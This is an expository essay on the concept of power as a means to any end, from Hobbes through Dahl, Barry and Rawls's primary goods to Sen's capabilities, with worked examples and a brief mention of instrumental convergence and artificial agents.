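# Power as the capacity to pursue any goal: the human concept and its application to artificial agents

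## The idea of power as a means to any end

In politics, power usually means the ability of one person or group to direct what others do. In a wider sense, a person has power to the extent that she can get what she wants, whether or not anyone has to obey her. Money, health, allies and a good reputation all seem to give almost anyone this wider kind of power, whatever their goals. A car, for example, is useful to both a missionary and a bank robber. If so, it should be possible to say how much power someone has without knowing what she intends to do with it. Philosophers, economists, social scientists and, more recently, AI researchers have relied on some version of this idea.

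The classic statement of this idea is in the tenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), where the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defines a person's power as his "present means" to obtain "some future apparent good". Hobbes explains in the sixth chapter that people call whatever they desire good, and that nothing is good apart from someone's desiring it. He calls a chain of consequences an apparent good when the good in it outweighs the bad as far as the person deliberating can see, which is seldom to the end. Power in this sense is therefore the means to whatever a person wants, whether revenge or a quiet garden, even if she is wrong about what will please her.

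Hobbes's definition requires only that power be a means to "some" good, where the general idea needs something closer to "any". The key to a wine cellar is power by the letter of his definition, although it is useful for hardly anything except getting wine. Hobbes is still the ancestor of the general idea because most of the things he lists after the definition are useful for a great many purposes.

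### What Hobbes counts as power

Hobbes sorts powers by where they come from. *Natural* powers are outstanding qualities of body or mind, such as strength, good looks, prudence, eloquence, generosity and noble birth. *Instrumental* powers are acquired through natural powers or by fortune, and help people acquire more. They include riches, reputation, friends and good luck, which he attributes to the secret working of God. In his view, power tends to grow, like fame, which increases as it spreads, or a heavy body, which moves faster the further it goes.

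Most of the entries give power through other people. Friends and servants are power because they add their strength to one's own. A reputation for power is power because people who need protection attach themselves to whoever seems able to give it. Riches are power only when their owner is generous, because a rich man who gives nothing away has no defenders and his wealth makes him a target for envy. In modern terms, his money is a *source of power* that protects him only after its *conversion* into friends. The sciences are a "small power" because so few people can recognise scientific ability that hardly anyone defers to it. Fortification and engines of war give more power because everyone can see what they are for.

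Field's *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (2014) reads this list as evidence that Hobbes had changed his mind. Eleven years earlier, in *The Elements of Law*, he had mostly identified power with a person's own faculties, though he also called it the excess of one person's power over another's. Riches and friends mattered as signs of the faculties that had won them. By *Leviathan*, on her reading, a thing is a power because of what its holder can do with it, regardless of where it came from. Even a false reputation for strength is a power if it makes people defer to its holder. A sovereign need not be stronger than anyone else, since soldiers, guards and judges carry out his commands because each expects the others to.

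Robison's *The Appearance of Power in Hobbes' Leviathan* divides commentators into individualists, who locate power in the capacities of single people, and relationists, who locate it in the relations between them. She holds that power belongs to an individual but appears only when someone else recognises it. Hobbes's text supports her, since he speaks of the power of "a man" and of "his" means, and since each man's own desire fixes what is good for him. But who owns power matters less to its generality than what it depends on, and Field's point about that holds on either reading. In Hobbes's own examples, an able general commands a high price in war and a low one in peace, while the reverse is true of an honest, learned judge, and noble birth is power only where the state grants nobles privileges. So a means that serves nearly every end in one country may serve very few in another.

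Later writers separate two kinds of power that Hobbes's list does not distinguish. *Power-to* is the ability to bring about outcomes, with or without controlling other people. A sailor who can cross the bay has it. *Power-over* is the ability to affect what another agent does, gets or wants. A harbour master has it over the sailor if he can keep her boat in port. Hobbes defines power-to, but many of his examples are of power-over, because getting most things done requires other people's help, or at least their non-interference.

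### Why people want more

Hobbes's best-known remark about power, in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, is that people in general have a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He says that greed is not always the cause. A person may be content with moderate power and still seek more, because he cannot be sure of keeping what he has without adding to it.

Hobbes sets out the mechanism in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, part of which appears in the selection *Hobbes on Power*. Someone who plants a field and builds a house where no government protects him has to expect that others will combine to take the crop, and perhaps his liberty or his life. The reasonable precaution is to act first and master anyone who might become dangerous. Hobbes adds that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their security requires. Once there are a few such people, even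 those who would happily stay within modest bounds have to expand, since they could not survive for long by only defending themselves.

In Chapter 11, Hobbes also gives a reason to seek power that has nothing to do with rivals. He denies that happiness is a state in which people stop wanting things. Getting one thing is only a step toward the next, so a person wants "to assure forever the way of his future desire". A lone castaway who expects his tastes to change would have this reason to keep tools he has no use for today. Kings have both reasons. They secure their power by laws at home and wars abroad, and then desire something new, whether fame, ease, or admiration for their skill in some art.

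The interpreters Robison surveys disagree about what explains the restless desire for power. Leo Strauss took it for an irrational appetite natural to human beings. D. D. Raphael thought that because power is by definition the means to satisfy desires, everyone naturally wants more and more of it. Gregory Kavka based his account on insecurity and on a distinction between dominators, who want power over others for its own sake, and moderates, who want it to protect their lives and possessions. Kavka seems closest to the text. Raphael's inference skips a step, because a thing can be useful, as a hammer is, without giving anyone a reason to want more and more of it. Hobbes's people keep seeking power because someone may take what they have, or because they may come to want something else. Hobbes also observes in the same chapter that people who love ease, or who want leisure for study, are inclined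 to obey a common power and let it protect them. This counts against any reading that treats the desire as an unconditional appetite.

Kavka's division is between what are usually called final and instrumental goals. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, as the conqueror wants his conquests. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve another goal, as the farmer wants a wall to protect his crop. Hobbes makes much the same distinction in chapter 6, between what is good as an end and what is good as a means. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some instrumental goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, just as the wall would help the farmer whatever he planned to grow behind it.

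### One person, three plans

A twenty-year-old woman will become a doctor, a farmer or a monk, but does not yet know which. She has some savings, good health, friends and a good reputation.

| | As a doctor | As a farmer | As a monk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Savings** | pay fees and cover years without a wage | buy land and seed, and carry her through a bad harvest | clear any debts that might keep her out; she gives the rest away |
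| **Health** | lets her stand the night shifts | lets her do heavy work outdoors | lets her rise early and share the manual work |
| **Friends** | study with her and introduce her to hospitals | lend machinery and help with the harvest | vouch for her, and then see much less of her |
| **Good name** | helps with admission, and later with patients | gets her credit from the seed merchant | persuades the community to take her in |

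Sources of power differ in *fungibility*, the degree to which a source that works in one area of life also works in others. Health comes closest to helping with every plan about equally. Money is highly fungible among things that people sell, so savings help a great deal in two of the cases, but they are of little use in the third because a place in a monastery is not usually for sale. A good reputation helps in all three, though for somewhat different qualities. The seed merchant wants to know that she pays her bills, and the abbot wants to know that she is patient and keeps her promises. Friendships are less fungible still, since a surgeon who admires her will probably not help to bring in the hay.

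It also matters that she already has these things. If she first had to spend ten years building up the savings, she would start medical school at thirty, and acquiring the general-purpose means would have left her less time for one of the goals they serve.

Decision theory, the study of how agents should choose when they are uncertain, gives a way to put numbers on her position. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how much an agent wants each one; let 100 stand for a life that goes as well as she could hope and 0 for a wretched one. A *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Her future is a lottery if, say, she has a 50% chance of turning out to want medicine, a 30% chance of wanting a farm and a 20% chance of wanting the monastery. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that with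 her savings she could reach 80 as a doctor, 70 as a farmer and 40 as a monk, and that without them the figures would be 50, 30 and 40. Then her expected utility is

- with savings: 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 69
- without savings: 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 42

The savings are worth 27 points to her, although she does not yet know what she will use them for. But this figure is an average over her possible goals, weighted by their probabilities, so it still depends on her goals. If she were certain to enter the monastery, the savings would be worth nothing, and if she were certain to study medicine, they would be worth 30 points. The calculation also treats a point of success as a doctor as equal to a point of success as a monk, which nothing in the example justifies.

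### Unknown to whom?

"Power is useful even when the goals are unknown" can describe three quite different situations, and it is easy to slide between them.

The agent in the example is unsure what she will want in the future. Hobbes thought this was the normal human condition. He says in chapter 6 that our bodies are always changing, so the same things cannot always arouse the same appetites in us. Until she has made up her mind about what she wants, such a person has to decide what to acquire and what to keep.

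Now suppose that she made up her mind years ago and told nobody. Her uncle, who doesn't know what she wants, would like to leave her something useful in his will. In the *Introduction* to *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains why such ignorance is common. Desire, fear and hope are alike in everyone, but what people desire, fear and hope for varies with their constitution and upbringing, and they can easily hide it. The uncle can ask his niece what she wants or look for evidence in how she behaves, though Hobbes warns that people often misread such evidence. If he does neither, money is a sensible bequest. But he shouldn't conclude from his own ignorance that she is probably trying to get money, because she may know exactly what she wants, and it may be the monastery.

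In the remaining case, a theorist knows what people want and leaves it out on purpose. An economist comparing the purchasing power of two households might have a complete record of what each family wants but set it aside because she is looking for a figure that does not depend on it. Hobbes does something similar when he defines power "universally". No discovery about anyone's mind could show that this choice was wrong. The theorist has to defend her method instead, either by giving a rule for weighing the different uses to which people might put the same means or by arguing that she can do without one.

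Hobbes's definition of power does not specify what people want, so by itself it does not predict what they will do. His prediction that they will seek more power depends on further premises about rivals and changing desires, so it is only as reliable for a given agent as those premises are.

Hobbes's account leaves three large questions open. The first is whether power is a general capacity, or only a common label for things like savings, friends and a good name, which help with very different ranges of plans. The second is whether anyone can measure such a capacity without reference to goals, or whether every measure depends on some view, perhaps a hidden one, about which goals count and how much. The third is whether the idea applies to artificial agents. Hobbes extends his terms to things that people make. In the *Introduction*, he credits clockwork automata with an artificial life and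 describes the state as an artificial man whose strength is the wealth of its members. His list of powers, however, presupposes creatures with bodies who live among neighbours able to love, fear and remember them. His definition is not enough to determine how much of that list has a counterpart for a computer program.

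## Is power relative to what its holder wants?

Suppose a woman inherits a newspaper, doesn't know what she wants to do with it, and leaves the editor alone for now. Most people would say she is already powerful. It isn't obvious that Hobbes could agree, since he defined power as the means to some apparent good, and she doesn't yet want anything a newspaper would help her get. Later writers most often start from one of three definitions, and how much power she has also depends greatly on which one we use.

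### Russell, Weber and Dahl

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Power: A New Social Analysis* (1938), defined power as "the production of intended effects". The heiress intends nothing in particular, so on a literal reading she has no power until she decides what to do. Russell held that if two people have similar desires, the one who achieves everything the other does, and more, has more power. But if two artists both want to paint good pictures and get rich, and one paints good pictures while the other gets rich, he thought there was no way to tell which of them had more power.

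In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will even against resistance, whatever that probability rests on. This suits the heiress better, because a probability can exist before anyone acts. If she decided tomorrow that the paper should oppose a new airport, it very likely would, even if the editor objected. But Weber wrote of a person's own will, and she has none about airports. She therefore counts as having power today only if Weber's definition covers whatever she might come to will. That reading seems reasonable, but there are very many things she might come to will, and Weber gave no rule for which of them count.

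The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), left the holder's wants out. For him, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A takes some step, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not take that step. Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1%, so Dahl has no power over Jones's reading by that means. A threat to fail him raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98. If the editor would print a certain story with probability 0.95 at the heiress's request and 0.05 otherwise, her M is 0.90, whether or not she cares about the story.

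Dahl said that M is independent of what A intends. He described a father who asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn. The request always makes the boy go swimming, when he would otherwise have stayed, so the father's M is −1. Dahl called this negative power, and conceded that people do not ordinarily think of it as power. The father reliably affects what his son does, but he doesn't benefit unless he learns to ask for the opposite of what he wants.

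The political scientist David Baldwin reports in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl added A's preferences to his definition in 1976, following a book by his student Jack Nagel. The change made it easier to deal with what Carl Friedrich had called the rule of anticipated reactions, where B does what A would like before A asks, as when an editor guesses the owner's opinions and prints them. But the heiress gives her editor nothing to guess at, so she has less power under the revised definition than under the 1957 one.

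Leaving wants out did not give Dahl a general way to compare people either. He could make ten students turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought no one could say who had more power without treating the two relationships as somehow comparable, because he knew of no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale. He had much the same difficulty as Russell, who could not rank his artists because they had satisfied different desires.

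His definition also covers only power-over. He limited it to relations among people for convenience, so M cannot measure a sailor's power to cross the bay alone.

### Power as a disposition

The political theorist Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), argues that power is a disposition, like solubility. Sugar in a dry bowl is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Similarly, an heiress has power if an editor would print a story at her request, and she has it even while she is asleep.

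Morriss names two errors that come from forgetting this. The *exercise fallacy* is to equate power with its exercise. Russell's word "production" encourages this error, as does any study that looks only at who won the arguments that actually took place. The *vehicle fallacy* is to equate power with whatever gives it, which this account calls a source of power. If the printers went on strike, the heiress would own the same shares but could do much less with them, so the shares are not her power. Dahl made a similar point about American presidents. Patronage and the veto are "inert" until a president uses them, and a list of such things helps to compare two presidents only if one can infer from it how senators would respond.

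Morriss also distinguishes *ability* from *ableness*. A person's abilities are what she can do when conditions are suitable, and her ableness is what she can do in her actual conditions. A pianist on a ship without a piano has the ability to play but not the ableness. People who call money useful for almost any purpose usually mean ability, and assume there are goods for sale. A rich man in a besieged town with nothing for sale still has the ability to buy bread, but he lacks the ableness and goes hungry like everyone else.

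If Morriss is right, power should be defined without reference to what a person actually wants. The pianist can play even if she has come to hate the piano, because having that power means only that she would play if she chose to. This seems the best answer to the puzzle about the heiress, who can do many things with a newspaper whether or not she ever wants to do any of them.

Power still depends partly on what its holder wants, because some abilities last only while the holder doesn't want to use them. A family might let an aunt manage its money because she doesn't want it for herself, and would remove her as soon as she did. Her signature is on the account, but she would not get the money if she wanted it. Even when a person could do everything on a list if she chose to, the list alone doesn't measure how much power she has. Comparing her power with someone else's also requires deciding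 which of the things they could do matter.

### Wanting less, and being lucky

A prisoner wants to see his daughter, choose his own work and walk in the yard at ten, but the guards allow only the walk. If he stops caring about the other two, he gets everything he wants. A definition of power as the share of one's wants that one can satisfy would make him three times as powerful, although nothing has changed outside his head. In *Power and Luck*, the sociologists Lukes and Haglund (2005) use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to fit what they believe they can get, and mention the fable of the fox and the sour grapes. They add that other people's power may help produce such preferences, most simply when censors control what someone believes. By this definition, the prisoner could therefore count as more powerful because the guards had influenced what he wants.

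The political philosopher Brian Barry offered a way round this problem in an essay entitled "Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?", whose definitions Lukes and Haglund set out. He took power to be the ability to change outcomes, from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction one desires. *Luck* is the probability of getting what you want without trying. *Decisiveness* is the increase in that probability if you do try. It follows that

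chance of success if you try = luck + decisiveness

The prisoner who wants only his walk has a luck of 1 and a decisiveness of 0. Wanting less has made him luckier but has not given him more power.

Decisiveness is not quite power either, because it depends on what others happen to want. For example, a council of five is voting on a footpath that Ruth, one of its members, wants. The other four each favour it independently with the same probability, and a coin toss settles ties. Ruth can vote or stay at home. In a second version, she can also overrule the result.

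| Chance that each of the others favours the path | Ruth's luck | Her decisiveness with one vote | Her decisiveness if she can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In the middle row, the other four can vote in sixteen equally likely ways. At least three of them favour the path in five of the sixteen, and they tie in six. If Ruth stays at home, she wins in the five cases and, because a coin toss settles ties, in half of the six, so her luck is 8/16. If she votes, she wins in all six ties, which raises her chance of winning to 11/16. Her decisiveness is the difference, 3/16, or about 0.19.

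With the right to overrule, she gets the path whenever she tries, so her decisiveness is 1 minus her luck. It falls from 0.97 among opponents to 0.03 among friends, although she holds the same right in every row. Barry therefore measured power by how much opposition a person can overcome, or more precisely by the range of unfavourable distributions of preferences across which she is decisive. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests tend to coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but no more powerful.

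The political scientist Keith Dowding similarly defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, taken across all possible worlds that differ from this one only in what other people want.

Barry and Dowding both vary everybody's wants except the holder's. So if Ruth cares only about footpaths, she gets a perfect score for her right to overrule, even if she has no say over the schools. A rich recluse who wants only fine weather counts as powerless because he can't change the weather, even though he could buy the newspaper tomorrow. The two definitions deal well with the prisoner who has trimmed his wants, and they were designed for political scientists who study people with known preferences. But they don't capture power that would be useful *whatever* its holder wanted. To capture that, one has to vary the holder's wants too and decide how much each possible want should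 count, as with the young woman's chances of turning out to want medicine, a farm or a monastery.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that the ordinary concept of power is ambiguous about whether power depends on what its holder wants. On one natural understanding, power is the ability to bring about the outcomes you desire. Someone who hopes to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals cannot use that notion, and needs one that does not depend on the agent's preferences.

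### Getting one's way without trying

Dowding used Barry's distinction to argue that capitalists enjoy "systematic luck". Governments that face elections and plan for the short term do not move to a socialist economy, so business owners get what they want without acting. He allowed that capitalists might also be powerful, which depends on whether they could respond if somebody challenged their interests.

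Lukes and Haglund reply, citing Barry himself, that capitalists constrain politicians by going about their ordinary business, since a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how investors behave. They also object that luck explains nothing. A single match between someone's interests and what happens may be luck, as when a person wins a lottery, but a recurring match needs a mechanism to explain it. Scandinavian countries with a social democratic history distribute income and provide welfare differently from other capitalist countries, and Lukes and Haglund take this to show that political choices, rather than fate, determine how much power capitalists have.

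Most of this objection is more compatible with Barry's own definitions than it might seem. Investors have power if ministers court them because they would otherwise take their money elsewhere, even if none of them has ever lobbied anyone. They are merely lucky if ministers would have courted them even if they had been certain to stay. The phrase "without trying" is misleading because it makes such power look like luck, when people with great power often get their way without effort.

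The lack of opposition may result from an earlier conflict. Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian valley where mine owners and miners first fought openly, then the owners came to control which issues were raised, and eventually the miners acquiesced. Someone who arrived at the last stage would see no one opposing the owners, and might well think they were lucky.

Lukes and Haglund object more generally that power need not serve its holder's wants at all. When a judge sentences a defendant, the judge's personal wants are, or should be, irrelevant, and people comply because they accept the rules that make her a judge. Investors can put strangers out of work without intending to or even knowing it. A state can also show its power by not acting, as they think the United States did when it declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

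By then Lukes had revised his own account. In the second edition of *Power: A Radical View* (2005), he treats power as a capacity that its holder may never use or need to use. The heiress fits this account, since politicians who have never met her will be careful to return her calls. Baldwin describes a further revision. In the first edition (1974), Lukes required that A's power over B damage B's interests, but he dropped this requirement because of cases such as teaching, parenting and seat belt laws. He kept a link to A's interests because, as Lukes and Haglund argue, a person who always loses is hardly powerful.

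Baldwin objects that this link leads to absurd conclusions in some obvious cases. Japan had the power to attack Pearl Harbor, and parents who bankrupt themselves to send their children to college had the power to pay the fees. He quotes Dahl's argument that people who define power and interests independently can still say everything they wanted to say about both. Baldwin seems right about the definition, because whether someone had power is a separate question from whether she gained by using it.

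The link to interests is harder to avoid when comparing amounts of power. Lukes and Haglund hold that one person has more overall power than another if she can bring about more *significant* outcomes, and that nobody can judge significance without making value judgements. Dahl's examination and the parking police are examples. Moving from wants to interests doesn't remove the need to assign weights to outcomes, but it means an observer assigns them instead of the holder.

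### Enough power, or more than someone else?

Hobbes argued early on, in *The Elements of Law*, that power is the excess of one person's power over another's, because one man's power resists and hinders another's, and equal powers, when opposed, destroy each other. On this view, a person can have power only by having more of it than somebody else. Field illustrates the idea with two people who race to grab an apple. The slower one gets nothing from his speed, though he may be a fine runner.

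Field doubts that Hobbes kept to this strict definition, even in the same book, since he described evenly matched people as having equal power, when by that definition they would have none. She points out that friends are also a problem for the definition, because their powers add up instead of cancelling out. Philip Pettit, one of the interpreters whom Robison surveys, states the comparative idea more carefully. He says that where people compete for resources, having enough to outdo the others matters more to each of them than the absolute quantity. His claim leaves open what happens where they don't compete.

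Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza together. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any one of them suggested something else, the rest would go along with it. Each of them can therefore be sure of getting any combination of toppings they ask for. Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence outcomes, and in that sense each friend has absolute power over the pizza, though none has more than the others.

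The example works because Tarsney holds the friends' meekness fixed. Dowding would vary what the others want, and among stubborn companions the same person might get none of the toppings she wants. In Morriss's terms, each friend has the ableness to choose the pizza, but she may not have a general ability to get her way at dinner. Two friends also could not use their power to get different pizzas at the same time.

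Tarsney does not think the case is typical. When agents want different things and will not defer, he says, power must be at least partly rivalrous, because one of them can get her way only if the others lack the power to stop her. So whether one person's gain in power is another's loss depends on what the others want and how firmly they want it. It also depends on the kind of power. Being able to swim saves a person from drowning however many others can swim, but only one person can have the fastest boat in the harbour. *Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015) points out that even Dahl's concept of power-over is not zero-sum. Two colleagues may each be able to get the other to do things, and one's M can rise without the other's falling.

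The social psychologist Felicia Pratto (2015), in *On power and empowerment*, proposes to stop defining power by social relations. She asks whether she has more power than Montezuma, the Aztec ruler. He could hire an army, and she can fly in aeroplanes and listen to Mozart and Verdi. If power exists only within a relationship, the question makes no sense, because she and Montezuma have no relationship. Yet they differ in what they can do. Montezuma could not fly because nobody had invented the aeroplane, whatever his talents or his hold over other people.

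In Pratto's account, a person is empowered when her goals can be fulfilled, which depends on both her capacities and what her surroundings provide. A skilled stonemason cannot build a wall without stones. If the only stones are too heavy to lift, he can get stronger or someone can break them up, and either change gives him the power to build. This account is close to Morriss's concept of ableness. It also removes a contradiction that Pratto finds in relational theories, where power is sometimes not needing anyone and sometimes what one gains through other people. For her, independence and allies are both ways to meet one's goals, and which works better depends on the goal and the circumstances.

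But because Pratto defines empowerment by the party's own goals, the prisoner who has given up on his daughter is again a problem, since he can achieve his one remaining goal in the yard. Pratto answers that staying alive is the most basic goal of all living things, so well-being provides an absolute standard. By that standard a starving man lacks power, whatever he has persuaded himself to want. This helps less with the prisoner, who is adequately fed, and a hunger striker plainly puts something else above staying alive. Pratto also says that the quality of a person's choices depends partly on the number and variety of actions open to her, and partly on how desirable those actions and their likely results are. An observer could count the actions without asking what she wants, but could not judge their desirability that way. When Pratto compares what Montezuma's riches enabled him to do with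 what her own enable her to do, she concludes that it is impossible to say who could do more.

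## Political philosophy: are there goods that serve every plan of life?

Pratto did not have to settle whether she or Montezuma was able to do more, but a government that taxes some people to help others has to decide who is worse off. Its citizens want such different things from life that they would not accept a measure based on someone else's religion or ambitions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls proposed a measure that he hoped they could share. He compared people by their shares of *primary goods*, things that every rational person presumably wants, whatever else she wants.

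### Choosing without knowing one's own aims

Rawls imagines a group of people who have to agree on principles for the main institutions of their society. They choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, so none of them knows her social position, how clever or strong she is, or what she values in life. A person in this position has no reason to insist on subsidised opera, for example, since she may turn out to dislike it. Rawls thinks the agreement will be fair because nobody can tailor the principles to her own situation.

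A person behind Rawls's veil of ignorance has to choose principles without knowing her own aims, so she can't ask which principles would best serve them. Rawls has her ask instead which would bring her more primary goods. The philosopher János Kis points out in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the only relevant thing these people know about their wants is that they prefer some primary goods to none, and more to less. The argument therefore works only if primary goods don't favour some ways of life over others.

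Rawls concludes that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, as extensive as possible. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged and everyone has a fair chance at the better positions. The first principle has priority, so a society may not give up basic liberties for higher incomes. Someone who might hold any faith or none has a strong reason to protect liberty of conscience, and someone who might be among the poorest has a reason to care how the poorest live.

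Rawls's later essay *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982) groups the goods under five headings and explains why people behind the veil would want each of them:

- Basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience, allow people to work out what they think is worth doing and to reconsider it.
- Freedom of movement and a free choice of occupation, with a range of opportunities, allow them to act on their decision or change it.
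- The powers of offices and positions of responsibility give scope to their capacity to govern themselves.
- Income and wealth have exchange value, so they help directly or indirectly with a wide range of ends, "whatever they happen to be".
- The social bases of self-respect are the features of institutions that people normally need if they are to have a sense of their own worth and pursue their aims with confidence.

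This list leaves out friends and a good name, which Hobbes counted as power. Rawls was looking for things that a society's institutions can distribute or guarantee, and institutions cannot provide people with friends.

Ignorance of one's aims doesn't lead to this list by itself. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that a person behind such a veil has an equal chance of being anyone, and from this he argued for maximising the sum of everyone's utility. In *Equality of What?*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1979) finds it very unclear what people in that situation would choose. Harsanyi's method requires comparing the satisfaction of people with opposed aims. Rawls wanted to avoid such comparisons, so he needed a list that people with opposed aims could all accept.

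### Do the goods favour some plans?

Adina Schwartz objected in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973) that people who assume more wealth is always better will design a society for those who want more wealth. Once the veil of ignorance is lifted, one of them may discover that she is a socialist to whom such a society is unacceptable. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Rawls's book in the same year, argued that Rawls's list of primary goods favours individualistic aims over those that depend on how people live together.

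A man who wants to be a monk is not a serious problem for Rawls, because he can give his money away and freedom of religion lets him enter the monastery. Schwartz's socialist can also refuse a high income, but she would still live among people who have organised their working lives around getting one.

Nagel's objection is harder to answer. Primary goods can be useful for every plan of life and still help some plans much more than others. Suppose that the families in a village want to farm their land in common for generations, while a woman in the nearest city wants to trade shares. They all have the same income and liberties. The villagers can pool their savings to buy land, and freedom of association lets them run it as they like. But freedom of movement also lets their children leave, and if most of them do, the plan fails however much money remains. The trader's plan doesn't depend on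 the next generation sharing her aims, so the same goods help her much more.

In the 1982 essay, Rawls admits that his book did not make clear whether social theory alone could establish what the primary goods are, or whether the list depended on a particular conception of the person. He now says it does depend on one. A survey of what people actually want would not produce the list, and he thinks it might find few or no common ends. Primary goods are what people need *as citizens* who cooperate on fair terms over a whole life. Rawls attributes two highest-order interests to such citizens, one in developing and using a sense of justice and the other in being able to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. He compares working out what citizens need with the way a doctor considers what a patient needs to recover.

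This reply gives the socialist a reason to want liberty of conscience, since she may change her mind about socialism. It does not show that the goods help her or the villagers as much as they help the trader, and Rawls doesn't claim that they do. He says that citizens' various plans require "roughly the same primary goods", and that the goods serve a sufficiently wide range of ends. He thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to help everyone pursue their ends whatever they are, since some people want to oppress others for its own sake. He returned to the charge of an arbitrary bias towards individualism in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, treating it as a misunderstanding of his view.

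This retreats considerably from an account of means to *any* end. Rawls can leave out people's particular aims only because he gives all citizens two shared aims, which also help decide which goods matter most. That may be a good way to settle what citizens can fairly claim from one another. But he offers his index of primary goods only for judging a society's basic institutions, and says whether it suits other comparisons is a separate question.

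Rawls sets out the contrast with utilitarianism in two formulas. A utilitarian who wants to compare how well off people are needs a function of the form

w = u(x, y)

where w is a person's well-being, x describes her circumstances, including her possessions, rights and opportunities, and y describes everything about her that affects her satisfaction, including her abilities and final goals. Rawls replaces it with

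g = f(x, p)

where g is her index of primary goods, x now covers only those goods, and p describes a normal, fully cooperating citizen. Since p is the same for everyone, two people with the same goods always get the same score, however much they differ in other ways.

Rawls's index of primary goods gives two people with equal incomes the same score, even if one is content with milk, bread and beans and the other is miserable without expensive wine. Rawls welcomes this result because he thinks people have some part in forming their tastes. Those with cheap tastes have presumably adjusted them to the income they could expect, and he thinks it would be unfair to give them less in order to pay for someone else's wine. It is harder to argue that people have a part in forming their bodies.

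### The same income, different abilities

Ana and Ben each have an income of 2,000 a month and spend 1,400 of it on rent, food and other ordinary costs. Ben has a bus pass. Ana uses a wheelchair that costs 3,600 and lasts five years, or 60 a month, and repairs cost another 40 a month. The local buses have steps, so she travels by accessible taxi.

| Monthly amounts | Ben | Ana | Ana, if she could board the buses |
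|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Ordinary costs** | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| **Wheelchair and repairs** | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Transport** | 60 | 350 | 60 |
| **Left over** | 540 | 150 | 440 |

In what Rawls calls its simplest form, his second principle compares people by income and wealth alone, so it treats Ana and Ben as equally well off if neither has savings. If Ana earned 2,200, she would rank above Ben, although she would have 350 left over and he would have 540. Buses without steps would be worth 290 a month to her but wouldn't change her income. If the council meets up a flight of stairs, she can't attend however much money she has, unless someone installs a lift.

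Sen argues that cases like hers are not rare exceptions. What people can do with the same goods varies with their health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size, since a bigger person needs more food and clothing. Later literature calls these *conversion factors*. Sen sees an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's approach because it treats goods themselves as advantage, when advantage is a relation between goods and the person who has them.

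Measuring satisfaction would not solve the problem. Sen imagines a disabled man who is as happy as anyone else, because he is cheerful by nature or expects a reward in the afterlife. Like the prisoner who wants only his walk in the yard, he lacks something that his state of mind doesn't reveal. Sen calls what is missing *basic capabilities*, the ability to do certain basic things such as moving about, getting enough to eat, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines capabilities more broadly as people's real opportunities "to do and be what they have reason to value".

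A capability in this sense is close to what Morriss called ableness, since it covers what Ana can do with her actual body in the town where she lives. Rawls left her body out of the comparison by using the same p for everyone in his formulas. Sen brings it back in without making the result depend wholly on how much she enjoys going out.

Rawls partly conceded this. In the 1982 essay he sets special medical needs aside and assumes that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range, because he considers justice among fully cooperating citizens the first problem to solve. But he adds in a note that Sen's basic capabilities may be an essential complement to primary goods in the cases he has left out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* reports that he returned to such "problems of extension" at the end of his career.

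### Which abilities count?

If Ben can do everything Ana can do and can also get around more cheaply, he has more capabilities than she does on almost any view. But suppose Ana reads Arabic and plays the cello, and Ben does neither. Each can then do things the other can't, and comparing them is difficult for the same reason as comparing Russell's two artists. Counting abilities doesn't help much, because playing the cello could be one ability or as many as there are pieces she knows.

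Sen admits that combining capabilities into an index is a serious problem, much like combining primary goods. Where people's preferences broadly agree, some bundles of capabilities will rank above others. For the rest, he says, we have to rely on a society's established conventions about what matters more, so the weights will differ between cultures. The encyclopedia's definition has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide what people have *reason* to value.

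The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum was willing to commit herself to a list. It has ten entries:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation with others
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material

Nussbaum asks governments to bring everyone up to a threshold in each capability on her list. A large surplus of play therefore can't make up for a lack of health, which removes much of the need to weight the capabilities against each other. She also asks governments to secure each ability rather than make people use it. A monk who fasts is still able to eat, so the list suits him better than a calorie target would.

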